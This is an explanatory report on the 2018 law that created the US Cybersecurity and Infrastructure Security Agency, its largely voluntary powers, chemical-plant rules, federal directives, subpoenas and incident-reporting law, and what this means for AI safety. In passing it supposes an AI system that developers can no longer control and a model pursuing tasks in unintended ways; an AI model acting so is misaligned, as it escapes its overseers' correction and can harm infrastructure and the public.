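# The 2018 CISA Act and what a defensive agency with little regulatory power can do for AI safety

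## What is CISA, and what did it replace?

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian cyber defense agency of the United States. It is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and helps organizations inside and outside the federal government protect their computer systems and physical facilities. Congress created it through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018 (the 2018 Act), which renamed and reorganized the National Protection and Programs Directorate (NPPD), a part of DHS that had existed since 2007. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has the same acronym, but it covers the exchange of threat information and did not create the agency.

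### What CISA does

CISA works most closely with civilian federal agencies. Its Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program gives them tools to monitor their networks, and its intrusion detection system, EINSTEIN, looks for malicious traffic. CISA also manages the .gov internet domain. It issues binding operational directives, which apply to these agencies but not to companies. In a typical directive, CISA identifies a software flaw or an unsafe configuration that the agencies must fix.

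CISA offers voluntary help to companies, utilities, states and cities. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists vulnerability scanning, intrusion monitoring, threat reports and self-assessment tools among the services that CISA has offered for free. Advisers in its regional offices visit local operators. CISA also funds the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, a public catalog of known security flaws that defenders use to confirm they are discussing the same one. After an attack, CISA can help an organization protect and restore its systems. Officials call this asset response, to distinguish it from pursuing the attacker.

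Some of these services reach few clients for a country the size of the United States. In a penetration test, CISA's staff try to break into a client's systems, with permission, to find the weak points before attackers do. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut this program by about 60 percent, listed in the proposal as roughly 240 fewer tests, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. That implies CISA now runs about 400 tests a year.

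CISA's work also includes physical security. It has had teams for bombing prevention, school safety and chemical plant security, and one division works to keep emergency radio and telephone systems running. In September 2026 its acting director, Nick Andersen, was dealing with an Iran-linked hacking campaign against American water utilities and preparing infrastructure operators for a possible conflict with China over Taiwan. Cybersecurity Dive reported that AI was also a high priority for him, because operators expect AI tools to expose more flaws in their networks than they can repair. He said they feared being "crushed and overwhelmed with vulnerabilities."

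Congress gave CISA about $2.6 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, with $2.2 billion for operations and $386 million for procurement and construction. The total was about $300 million less than the year before, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). A stopgap law holds most federal programs at fiscal 2026 funding levels through December 11, 2026, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

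Staff numbers fluctuate more. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Congress in June 2026 that CISA had about 2,200 people, down from 3,400 before President Trump's second term, and that he wanted 2,800. CyberScoop's *DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin pinpoints optimal CISA staffing levels* (2026) describes the headcount as constantly changing. By September, about 250 recruits had tentative offers and were waiting for a start date.

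CISA's responsibilities may also grow. In *A Review of the Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Mullin and Edgar (2026) asked Congress for $2.5 billion for the agency and proposed giving it many functions of the DHS office that counters weapons of mass destruction. Those functions include the National Biosurveillance Integration Center and BioWatch, a program that watches for biological attacks. They also said the budget would return CISA to its "original mission" of securing cyberspace and protecting critical infrastructure.

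### Critical infrastructure and its sectors

Congress defined "critical infrastructure" in 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks, as physical or virtual systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Power plants and payment networks can both qualify.

This definition is too broad to settle which assets count as critical. DHS began a database of critical assets that held 160 entries in 2003. By 2006, after DHS had asked the states for nominations, the database held 77,069, and the department's inspector general found petting zoos and water parks among them. Congress then ordered a more selective list, which had 1,404 assets in May 2021, 88 of them at the most critical level. The Congressional Research Service notes that even CISA staff told government auditors the results were of little use.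 Soon after its founding, CISA tried a different approach and drew up 55 "national critical functions," which are things the country must be able to keep doing, regardless of which facilities do them.

For everyday purposes the government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. Each has a sector risk management agency, the federal agency that leads the government's work with that sector. (The 2018 Act uses an older name, Sector-Specific Agency.) The Congressional Research Service lists them as follows:

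| Lead agency | Sectors |
| --- | --- |
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Homeland Security and the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| Homeland Security and Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
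| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

DHS leads or shares the lead in ten sectors. Cybersecurity Dive counts eight that CISA supports itself, presumably the eight in the first row.

AI has no sector of its own. The information technology sector includes hardware manufacturers, software developers and service providers, so a company that builds AI models fits there most naturally, and CISA would be its lead agency. Andersen said in September that the sector's industry council had become "the everything council" because officials kept encouraging newcomers to join it, including data center operators and the owners of undersea cables.

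The federal agency that leads a sector does not necessarily regulate it. Private companies own much of the country's critical infrastructure, and since a 1998 presidential directive the government has mostly relied on their voluntary cooperation. The owners decide how much risk to accept and how much to spend on reducing it. Federal agencies assess the risk to the country as a whole, share information and try to persuade. Some lead agencies can do more. For example, the Secretary of Energy can order electricity companies to take emergency measures once the government has declared a grid security emergency.

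Leaving the decision to owners is a weakness because the damage may spread well beyond them. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire broke out at a small natural gas pumping station in rural Michigan. The governor had to ask residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the gas distribution system from collapsing, and carmakers temporarily shut their plants. The utility's own investigation found that it had maintained the equipment properly, yet within hours its private business risk had become a problem for the whole state. Cyberattacks raise the same problem, and attackers deliberately look for facilities like this one.

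CISA's role in this arrangement is to coordinate. A presidential memorandum of April 2024 made CISA's director the National Coordinator for critical infrastructure, and the director co-chairs the council of senior officials from the agencies involved. According to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, that council reviewed the 16 sectors before the memorandum, considered adding new ones, and reached a consensus among its 30 member departments and agencies for the first time since 2013.

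Cooperation also requires that companies can discuss their weaknesses with officials in private. From 2006, meetings held under DHS's Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council were exempt from the federal law on open advisory committees. DHS abolished the council in March 2025. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, followed in the summer of 2026, and CISA runs it and appoints its members. According to CyberScoop, ANCHOR-CI has four types of council, which cover the official sectors, threats that cut across sectors, particular industries, and regions. In September CISA was still reviewing industry groups' applications, so it is too early to know how well the new councils work.

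### From NPPD to CISA

Congress set up DHS in 2002 by merging nearly three dozen federal bodies, and the new department took over their responsibility for protecting infrastructure. In 2007 it formed NPPD to reduce threats to the country's physical and digital infrastructure. The directorate ended up with five offices. Some did the work that CISA does now, on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. Others were rather loosely connected to that work. The Office of Biometric Identity Management looks after the fingerprints and other biometric records that officials use to check people's identities, and the Federal Protective Service guards federal buildings.

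NPPD's full name, the National Protection and Programs Directorate, mentioned neither computers nor infrastructure. This was unhelpful because the directorate depended on voluntary cooperation from utilities and companies. Its leaders wanted a name that told them, and possible recruits, what the organization did. They also wanted the directorate to have the standing of an operational component, the department's term for a part that carries out missions itself, as the Coast Guard and the Secret Service do.

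Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, introduced a bill to this effect, H.R. 3359, on July 24, 2017. It had bipartisan support, and its 11 cosponsors included Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, a Democrat on the same committee. Three other House committees shared jurisdiction over the bill and let it go to the floor. The House passed it by voice vote on December 11, 2017, and the Senate passed an amended version by unanimous consent on October 3, 2018. The House accepted the Senate's changes on November 13, and President Trump signed the bill on November 16.

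Ripon Advance's *McCaul’s bipartisan bill elevating nation’s cybersecurity mission becomes law* (2018) reported the reasons McCaul gave on the day of the signing. He cited what he saw as increasingly frequent hacking by foreign states and data breaches at well-known companies. He expected the change to improve the security of federal networks and make it easier to share information with the private sector. His committee added that the law would require DHS to give infrastructure operators, including those who run elections, better support and would encourage the hiring of skilled people.

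These are press statements made at a moment of victory, so they are a poor guide to any doubts or bargaining along the way. They still indicate what kind of change McCaul thought he was making. He said the reorganization would "better match the structure with its current authorities," implying that NPPD already had the authorities but lacked the right structure. He did not promise any new power over companies. CISA's notice of the signing, *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency*, has the same emphasis: the Act "elevates the mission" of NPPD, and that mission requires "coordination and collaboration" with government and private organizations.

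The new agency therefore resembled NPPD in most respects. Christopher Krebs, who had led NPPD, became its first director. The biometrics office moved to another part of DHS, and the future of the Federal Protective Service was still undecided when CISA was created. CISA had a narrower focus and a clearer name than NPPD, but it still depended on persuasion.

### Regulatory power, offensive missions and AI safety

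Regulatory power is the legal authority to impose duties on private parties and enforce them, rather than only advise them. A food inspector who can close a dirty restaurant has it. CISA has had this power in a few narrow areas, and Congress has both expanded and reduced it since 2018.

An offensive mission is a legal assignment to break into, exploit or disrupt other parties' computer systems. U.S. military and intelligence agencies have such missions, but CISA does not. Its penetration tests use some of the same skills, but the system's owner agrees to the test and receives the results.

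AI safety advocates are people and organizations working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. That harm could come from misuse, such as criminals using a model to attack a hospital's network, from an accident, or from an AI system that its developers can no longer control. Many advocates want someone in government to be able to tell AI developers what to do. CISA usually cannot do that, and it has no mandate to disable a dangerous system that belongs to someone else. It does have technical staff, relationships with infrastructure operators across the country, and the lead role for the sector in which AI developers most naturally fall. What can such an agency do for people who want AI made safer?

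## What did the 2018 Act give CISA, and what did it withhold?

The *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018* takes up 19 pages in the official collection of federal laws. About eight of those pages only correct names and section numbers in older laws, and the passages that determine CISA's powers are much shorter.

The 2018 Act has six sections. Section 2 adds a new title, with four-digit section numbers, to the Homeland Security Act of 2002, the law that set up DHS. Section 2202, which describes CISA, is in that title and is therefore part of the 2002 law as amended. Sections 5 and 6, which limit the effect of the 2018 Act, are part of the 2018 Act alone.

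### A new name for NPPD

Section 2202(a), headed "Redesignation," renamed NPPD as CISA from November 16, 2018, and made any mention of NPPD in a federal law, regulation, map or other document count as a mention of CISA. CISA therefore kept NPPD's powers without Congress having to grant them again. The renaming added no powers, so if no law had let NPPD fine a power company, CISA could not do so either.

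The same approach applied to people: Krebs could stay on, now as CISA's director, without a new appointment.

### The Director's duties

Section 2202(c) lists eleven duties for the Director, most of which involve organizing. The Director leads CISA's programs, coordinates with other federal bodies, makes sure CISA's divisions communicate with each other, writes strategic plans and conducts outreach. The last item leaves the list open by including any other duties and powers "prescribed by law or delegated by the Secretary."

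For a company that owns critical infrastructure, the most important item is (c)(5), which requires the Director to provide owners and operators with analyses, expertise and technical assistance "upon request." If CISA's staff learn of a flaw in the software that runs a water utility's pumps, they can warn the utility and offer to help fix it. If the utility does not reply, (c)(5) does not let them enter the plant, order a repair or impose a fine. It would give them no more power over an AI developer whose servers they thought were poorly protected.

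The duty in (c)(3) differs because it concerns the government's own computers. It requires the Director to carry out the Secretary's responsibilities to secure federal information systems, and it does not include the words "upon request." Those responsibilities come from older information security laws, which are also the legal basis for CISA's binding operational directives.

Under (c)(1), the Director also leads "national cybersecurity asset response activities." Congress defined these in section 2201 as five kinds of work:

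- giving technical assistance to entities affected by cybersecurity risks, so that they can protect their assets, deal with vulnerabilities and reduce the impact of incidents;
- identifying other entities that may be at risk, and assessing their exposure to the same or similar vulnerabilities;
- assessing risks to a whole sector or region, including effects that could cascade from one system to another, and developing ways to reduce them;
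- facilitating information sharing and operational coordination with "threat response";
- advising on how to use federal resources to speed up recovery.

This definition lets CISA help before an attack as well as after one, because an entity can be "affected by cybersecurity risks" before anyone has broken in. The Act leaves "threat response" undefined, but officials use the term for pursuing the attacker, which is mainly the work of other agencies.

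### The Secretary's authorities

Section 2202(e) lists 17 responsibilities relating to cybersecurity and infrastructure security. They formally belong to the Secretary of Homeland Security, to whom CISA's director reports.

Section 2202(e) contains almost none of the powers that a regulator's founding law usually grants to write binding rules, inspect premises, demand records and punish violations. Its typical verbs are "assess," "recommend," "disseminate," "consult" and "coordinate." The table compares several provisions by whether a company could refuse to cooperate.

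| Provision | Task | Can a company refuse? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2202(c)(5) | Give infrastructure owners technical assistance | Yes; CISA helps those who ask |
| 2202(e)(1)(B) | Assess the vulnerabilities of critical infrastructure | Yes; there is no right to enter or inspect |
| 2202(e)(1)(F) | Recommend protective measures | Yes |
| 2202(e)(1)(K) | Request information about threats | Yes |
| 2202(e)(1)(Q) | Carry out security programs for chemical facilities and ammonium nitrate | No, if the program's rules apply to it |

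The Secretary's duty under (e)(1)(D) to "ensure" timely access to all the information the department needs is weaker than it looks. The duty operates through an older section of the 2002 law on access to government-held information, and the only source it names is other federal agencies. To get information from a company, the Secretary can "request" it under (e)(1)(K) and may sign cooperative agreements to obtain it.

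Many items on the list concern terrorism, including the assessment of how likely particular attacks are to succeed, because Congress reused text from 2002. For example, it moved the duties to write a national infrastructure protection plan and to recommend protective measures from paragraphs (5) and (6) in an earlier part of the Homeland Security Act to section 2202(e), with small changes. A reader who sees only the new section, with its heading about the "authorities of the Secretary," could easily mistake it for a grant of new powers.

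### Protection for companies that share information

An agency that can only request information needs to give companies a reason to provide it. A utility may worry that a description of its own weak points could reach a journalist, a competitor or an opposing lawyer.

Under a law Congress passed in 2002, if a company voluntarily gives DHS information about its critical infrastructure and asks for protection, the information is exempt from public records requests, and others generally cannot use it directly against the company in a civil lawsuit. Officials call such information Protected Critical Infrastructure Information. The 2018 Act moved these rules into the same title as CISA, as sections 2221 to 2225, and changed only their cross-references. Section 2202(e)(1)(J) also requires the Secretary to protect material received under the law from unauthorized disclosure and use it only for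 official duties.

These protections matter more for CISA than they would for a regulator, which could demand the same facts. But they cover only the information a company submits, so they do not shield the company from an agency or litigant that learns the same facts in another lawful way.

### Sections 5 and 6

Section 5 of the 2018 Act is a rule of construction, an instruction about how to interpret the law. It bars reading the Act as giving the Secretary any authorities, "including programmatic, regulatory, or enforcement authorities," beyond those that existed on the day before enactment.

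The rule matters most where the Act's language is broad. Section 2202(c)(4), for example, requires the Director to coordinate a national effort to "secure and protect against" risks to critical infrastructure. Under Section 5, that duty does not imply a power to give orders, although a government lawyer might argue that nobody can secure a dam without being able to order its operator to change its passwords. If the Secretary could not have given that order on November 15, 2018, the 2018 Act did not authorize it.

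But the same words leave existing powers alone. Whatever DHS could compel before the Act, it could still compel afterward.

The rest of section 5 bars reading the Act as reducing or otherwise affecting the existing authority of any other federal agency or any other part of DHS. Section 2202(i), the savings clause, repeats much of this inside the Homeland Security Act. CISA could coordinate its work with that of the Department of Energy or the Environmental Protection Agency, but it did not acquire their powers.

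Section 6 authorizes no additional funds for the reorganization and requires DHS to carry out the Act with amounts that Congress had otherwise authorized. Congress still sets CISA's budget through annual spending laws, so the Act did not freeze it.

### Why is section 5 there?

The House Committee on Homeland Security's report on the bill, *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2017* (2017), restates the rule of construction but gives no reason for it. The committee held no hearing on the bill itself, although it listed earlier hearings that had informed the bill, including one in 2015 on reorganizing NPPD. It approved the bill by voice vote, without amendment. Any account of why Congress included the rule is therefore an inference.

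The sponsors may have wanted only a reorganization, as McCaul's remarks on the day of the signing suggest. The Congressional Budget Office found that the bill contained no mandates for private companies and would have a negligible effect on the federal budget. The committee expected it to require no new rulemaking. Section 5 made these assurances part of the law. That would have helped the bill pass without a fight, since companies had no new duties to oppose.

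A second motive may have been to reassure the rest of the government. The committee's report includes letters from the chairmen of the three other House committees that claimed jurisdiction over the subject. Greg Walden of Energy and Commerce stepped aside on the understanding that his committee's jurisdiction was "in no way diminished or altered." Trey Gowdy of Oversight and Government Reform reserved his committee's claims in similar terms. Bill Shuster of Transportation and Infrastructure also required the bill to include agreed changes before the House voted.

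The letters do not identify those changes, but the two House texts show how the bill was revised. The version that the committee sent to the floor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2017* (2017), said little about the agencies that lead the 16 sectors. CISA's Director was to work with them "to the extent required by law." The version that the House passed in December 2017 required the Director to develop ways to collaborate with them actively and often, and to brief Congress on the results. It also required the Secretary to write the national infrastructure plan in coordination with those agencies. Where the earlier text told the Secretary to "identify priorities" for protective measures, the later one said "make recommendations, including prioritization." It also described CISA's risk assessments as "by and for the Agency," presumably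 to make clear that they did not bind anyone else.

These edits show that other agencies, or their allies in Congress, were guarding their territory. But the rule of construction in section 5 was already in the bill when the committee approved it in July 2017, before the chairmen wrote their letters in December. The committee had not changed the sponsors' text, so McCaul and his cosponsors had included the limit from the beginning, perhaps because they expected such objections.

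The Senate continued in the same direction. The Congressional Record (2018) for October 3 contains a replacement text from Senators Ron Johnson and Claire McCaskill, and lists an amendment to it from Senator Lisa Murkowski. The enacted savings clause has a phrase, missing from the replacement text, that protects the authority of the lead agency for the energy sector's cybersecurity, which is the Department of Energy. Murkowski chaired the Senate's energy committee at the time, so her amendment is the likely source of the phrase.

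The final version of section 5 also closed a possible gap. The House had written that "nothing in this Act" conferred new authorities. Nearly everything about CISA is in text that the Act inserted into the 2002 law, so a lawyer might have argued that the rule did not cover that text. The enacted rule covers "this Act or an amendment made by this Act."

### What the Act did not rule out

The 2018 Act does not use the word "non-regulatory," though people often say it made CISA a non-regulatory agency. That is a fair summary of how CISA deals with most companies, but some of the Act's provisions suggest a regulatory role.

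The clearest example of CISA's regulatory power is the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a compulsory security program for high-risk chemical plants that lapsed in 2023. Congress wrote that the program "shall be located in" CISA and told the head of the Infrastructure Security Division to carry it out. It also made CISA responsible for carrying out regulations on ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can be made into explosives. The Act also requires CISA's privacy officer to study the privacy effects of "proposed rules of the Agency," which suggests that Congress expected CISA to propose some.

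None of this conflicts with section 5, because DHS already had the chemical program before the Act. Congress gave CISA no new regulatory power but let it keep what NPPD had.

The Act does not assign CISA offensive operations, such as breaking into an attacker's computers, though it does not ban them. The closest it comes to assigning them is section 2202(e)(1)(H), which mentions the "deterrence, prevention, or preemption" of terrorist attacks, but the task there is to pass information to other agencies and to companies. Section 2202(e)(4) allows staff of the National Security Agency and the Central Intelligence Agency to work at CISA on loan, for "analytic functions and related duties."

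The difference between a ban and silence matters to anyone who wants to change CISA's role. Because the Act is silent on an offensive mission, Congress could assign one by statute without first repealing a prohibition. Until then, the difference may have little practical effect, since a federal agency needs legal authority for what it does.

The same is true of regulatory power. Section 5 governs how people read the 2018 Act, but it cannot stop a later Congress from passing a different law. Congress amended CISA's founding section through four laws between December 2020 and December 2022. The Director must now appoint a cybersecurity coordinator in each state, manage the .gov domain and provide education and training. Congress also added a responsibility for developing the cybersecurity workforce.

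Most of these additions are services, which suggests that Congress still liked the original design. The words "upon request" remain in (c)(5). A 2021 amendment requires the Director to have at least five years' experience in fostering coordination and collaboration between the government, companies and others, but there is no requirement for enforcement experience. Congress has also given CISA some binding powers in other laws, though, and in 2022 it instructed the agency to write rules that require companies to report cyber incidents.

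### "Exclusively voluntary"

CISA's first leaders presented these limits as an advantage. On April 3, 2019, its chief counsel, Daniel Sutherland, spoke at an event for lawyers in North Carolina. According to the law-firm blog Password Protected (2019), he began by describing CISA as "non-regulatory, non-law enforcement, non-intelligence."

The audience helps explain the emphasis. Lawyers often advise a company on whom to call when it discovers a break-in, and they worry that a federal official who comes to help may later penalize the company. The blog concluded, as Sutherland presumably wanted, that CISA had no interest in bringing action against the victims of an attack. It also described the legal protections for information that companies share, and noted that CISA removes identifying details before passing some of it on.

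The blog also gave lawyers a more self-interested reason to cooperate. Some states require companies to maintain reasonable cybersecurity practices, and the blog suggested that working with CISA could help a client demonstrate compliance. It cited New York's rules for financial companies as an example. CISA could thus benefit from another regulator's power.

Krebs made a similar case to lawyers and industry officials at George Mason University's law school. "Everything that we're about is exclusively voluntary," he told them, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cyber chief Krebs says success of CISA depends on voluntary collaboration*. He said CISA could not require private companies to seek its help, and he urged them to collaborate more, citing, in part, the agency's experience with election security. States and localities run elections, so CISA had to win the trust of officials who did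 not work for the federal government.

Both men accurately described CISA's ordinary cybersecurity work with companies, and section 2202(c)(5) supports Krebs's point about seeking help almost word for word. But their statements were too broad as descriptions of the whole agency. Although Sutherland was right to call CISA "non-intelligence" in the sense that it is not one of the country's intelligence agencies, analyzing intelligence is the first responsibility listed in section 2202(e). And when he called CISA "non-regulatory," its inspectors were still enforcing mandatory security standards at chemical plants.

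## Whom can CISA compel, and to do what?

The strongest power CISA has ever had over private companies was CFATS, the chemical plant program, which it lost in 2023. Its remaining compulsory powers either bind other federal agencies or let it demand information. CISA's *Resources for Lawyers* lists the laws behind these powers, but it still describes CFATS as a running program.

### Chemical plants, until July 2023

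CFATS dates from 2006, when Congress told DHS to set security standards for chemical facilities that terrorists might attack or steal from. The Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act of 2014 became its new legal basis. DHS listed about 300 chemicals and a threshold quantity for each. Any facility that held more than the threshold had to report its stocks in an online survey called the Top-Screen. The program therefore covered warehouses, farm suppliers and university laboratories as well as chemical manufacturers, though Congress exempted water utilities and some other sites.

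CISA used the survey to estimate how much harm an attack on the site could do and how likely one was. Most sites posed too little risk for CISA to regulate them further. CISA sorted the rest, about 3,200 by mid-2023, into four tiers, with the most dangerous in tier 1. Each of these sites needed a security plan that met 18 standards covering matters such as fences, background checks and computer security. Inspectors visited before CISA approved the plan and returned later to check whether the company was following it.

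The standard on computer security gave CISA the power to make private companies protect their networks, which it has had nowhere else. But CISA could not dictate the method, because the 2014 law barred it from rejecting a plan over the presence or absence of a particular measure. For example, an inspector could find that thieves would reach a plant's chlorine too easily, but could not insist on a certain kind of fence.

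A company that ignored a compliance order risked a fine of up to $25,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation. CISA could also order a persistent offender to stop operating.

These powers were temporary. On July 25, 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the program for two years. Quick passage in the Senate required every senator's consent, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it, and CISA's authority expired a few days later. CISA could no longer demand a survey or a plan, enter a plant to inspect it, or fine anyone. It also stopped checking the names of people with access to dangerous chemicals against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot do themselves. Its chemical security staff still offered advice and site visits through a voluntary program called ChemLock.

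Supporters tried and failed to revive CFATS later in 2023 and in 2024, and the program still appears to be out of force. CFATS required high-risk plants to report significant security incidents. But in November, Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA.

The related power over ammonium nitrate has never had much effect. DHS proposed rules on sales of the chemical in August 2011, and CISA's page for lawyers still cites only that proposal.

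### Orders to federal agencies

CISA's broadest compulsory power is over other federal agencies. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue binding operational directives, which CISA prepares and agencies must follow. These directives implement the security policies of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

In 2015 Congress added emergency directives for urgent threats. CISA issued one in December 2020, after Russian spies had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management software. Agencies had to disconnect or switch off the affected versions.

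These powers cover only the civilian side of the government. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), directives do not apply to "national security systems," a legal category that includes classified military networks, or to certain other military and intelligence systems. CISA therefore cannot direct the security of some of the government's most sensitive computers, and presumably some of its most sensitive uses of AI.

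BOD 26-04, issued on June 10, 2026, is a good example of what a directive can demand. It sets deadlines for fixing software flaws. CISA gave AI as one of the reasons for it, because attackers who use AI may need less time to exploit a flaw once the patch is out. For each flaw, an agency has to answer four questions:

- Is the affected system exposed to the public internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog of those that attackers are known to have exploited?
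- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

If the first three answers are yes and the attacker would gain total control, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also look for signs that someone has already broken in. Other flaws have deadlines of up to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, and some low-risk flaws can wait for the system's next major upgrade. Agencies had until August 7 to revise their policies and must start meeting the deadlines on December 7, 2026.

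Three days is very little time for a large organization. CISA's accompanying guidance recommends that an agency determine within two hours whether a newly cataloged flaw calls for the fastest response. Within a day, staff should save any evidence that would be lost if they turned the machine off, and then apply critical patches. By the end of the third day, they should have a report on whether intruders got in. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and noted that the guidance does not address flaws that have no patch.

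Agencies' response to an earlier directive gives reason to doubt that they will comply on time. That directive set a deadline of June 2025 for adopting a set of secure settings for cloud software. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks 2026) describes a September 2026 report by the DHS inspector general, which found that 88 of 102 agencies had not adopted all of the mandatory settings. By February 2026 the number had fallen only to 78. The missing protections included multifactor authentication, a basic security measure.

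These figures count an agency as failing if it missed even one mandatory setting, so they don't measure how far behind the typical agency was. The inspector general attributed the failures to CISA's lack of authority to require full and timely compliance. The law makes directives compulsory but gives CISA no way to punish an agency that disobeys, such as by fining it or cutting its budget. According to SecurityWeek, agencies that missed deadlines under the previous patching directive faced no penalty. OMB has more leverage because it oversees agencies' budgets, but CISA has to persuade OMB to use it.

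#### How directives affect companies

CISA's directives do not bind companies. Chris Butera, the agency's acting head of cybersecurity, said of BOD 26-04 that "our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," according to AFCEA, an association for defense and technology professionals. A directive can still affect a company that sells to the government. CISA told agencies to review their contracts with firms that run systems for them, and those contracts can require the firms to meet the directive's deadlines.

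BOD 26-04 affected cloud companies within a week. FedRAMP, the federal program that certifies cloud services for government use, had planned to make new rules on handling software flaws mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. On June 16, 2026, FedRAMP (2026) announced that it had changed the date to December 7, 2026, to match the directive. It will revoke the certification of services that still do not follow the rules after March 7, 2027.

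An AI developer that sells agencies access to its models through a certified cloud service must also follow these rules or lose the business. That pressure lasts only as long as the developer wants government customers. The rules also cover only flaws in the computer systems that deliver the model. Even when those systems are fully patched, a model can give dangerous answers or pursue a task in ways its developer did not intend.

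A directive can also require civilian agencies to stop using a product. In 2017, before CISA had its present name, DHS ordered them to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. CISA could presumably use the same power against an AI product that endangered federal networks. But the 2017 directive did not require Kaspersky to change its software or stop selling it to other customers.

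### Finding the owner of a vulnerable device

CISA scans the internet for vulnerable equipment, but a scan does not always reveal whom to warn. Suppose it finds a pump controller with a known flaw at an internet address belonging to a telephone company. The controller probably belongs to one of the company's customers, perhaps a small water utility. The company knows which one, but privacy law limits what it can tell the government.

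Congress gave CISA subpoena power for this situation in the annual defense authorization act that became law on January 1, 2021 (now 6 U.S.C. § 659). CISA may use it only if it has found a specific vulnerability in an internet-connected system, has reason to believe the vulnerability relates to critical infrastructure, and cannot identify the system's owner. The power does not cover home computers, phones or other personal devices.

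CISA can subpoena basic subscriber details, such as a name, an address and the type of service, but not the customer's messages. Each subpoena can cover at most 20 devices or systems, and CISA must coordinate it with the Justice Department to avoid interfering with a criminal investigation. If the recipient refuses to comply, CISA can ask the Attorney General to enforce the subpoena in court.

Once CISA knows who the owner is, it has seven days to notify them. The notice must explain that responding is voluntary, and CISA's procedures cannot require the owner to do anything about the flaw, so the water utility can ignore the notice.

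Under the 2021 law, CISA may share what it learns from a subpoena with other agencies only for cybersecurity purposes or to enforce the subpoena, and it generally has to destroy personal information within six months. It must publish how many subpoenas it issues each year, how many owners it notified and, where practicable, how many devices its intervention helped secure. The law also bars reading the subpoena provision as a power to set cybersecurity standards for private infrastructure, a rule much like section 5 of the 2018 Act.

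The subpoena is of little use for AI safety. It might help CISA warn the unknown owner of a badly secured server in a data center, if the server had a connection to critical infrastructure. But CISA already knows who the leading AI developers are, and it cannot use this subpoena to ask them about their models.

### Incident reports under CIRCIA

CIRCIA is more ambitious. CISA describes these powers as "regulatory in nature" on its page for lawyers. The law took effect in March 2022, after the SolarWinds break-in and a 2021 ransomware attack that shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier to the East Coast. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) explains that the government had relied on victims to volunteer reports, and Congress wanted officials to know more about attacks on American networks.

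#### The duty to report

Under the U.S. Code, a "covered entity" must report a "covered cyber incident" to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. A covered company that notices strange traffic on Monday morning, and concludes on Wednesday morning that intruders have stolen its data, has until Saturday morning to report. A covered entity that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too minor to count as a covered incident. It must also update CISA when it learns something substantially new.

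None of this applies yet, because the reporting duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. Congress left it to CISA to define which entities and incidents the law covers.

#### What happens to a company that stays silent?

If CISA believes that a company has failed to report, it can request the information from the company under section 681d of the U.S. Code. The Director can issue a subpoena only if the company has not answered adequately within 72 hours. If the company ignores the subpoena, the Director can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who may bring a civil action. A judge can then order the company to comply and punish it for contempt if it refuses.

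The law sets no fine for simply failing to report. Before taking these steps, the Director must consider how hard it was to tell that an incident had occurred and how familiar the company was with CISA's procedures. State and local governments are exempt from the enforcement process, although the proposed rule would require many of them to report. CISA must publish a yearly count of its requests, subpoenas and referrals, so outsiders will be able to see whether it uses these powers.

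CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), would add some pressure through procedures for suspending or barring offenders from federal contracts, and through penalties for false statements. Losing federal contracts could hurt a large technology company more than any fine Congress would be likely to set.

#### What can regulators do with a report?

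Under CIRCIA, federal, state and local agencies may not regulate a company, or take enforcement action against it, using information they obtained solely through its report to CISA. This limit does not apply to an agency that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA. Regulators may also draw on the reports when they write general cybersecurity rules.

Under section 681e of the U.S. Code, the reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and litigants cannot use them as evidence in court. These protections also cover companies' voluntary reports.

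As with Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, a regulator can still act on the same facts if it learns them elsewhere. The protection is also much weaker for a company that waits for a subpoena. If its answers suggest a violation of the law, CISA may pass them to prosecutors or the relevant regulator, who may use them. A company that answers the earlier request for information keeps the full protection, so it has good reason to respond before CISA issues a subpoena.

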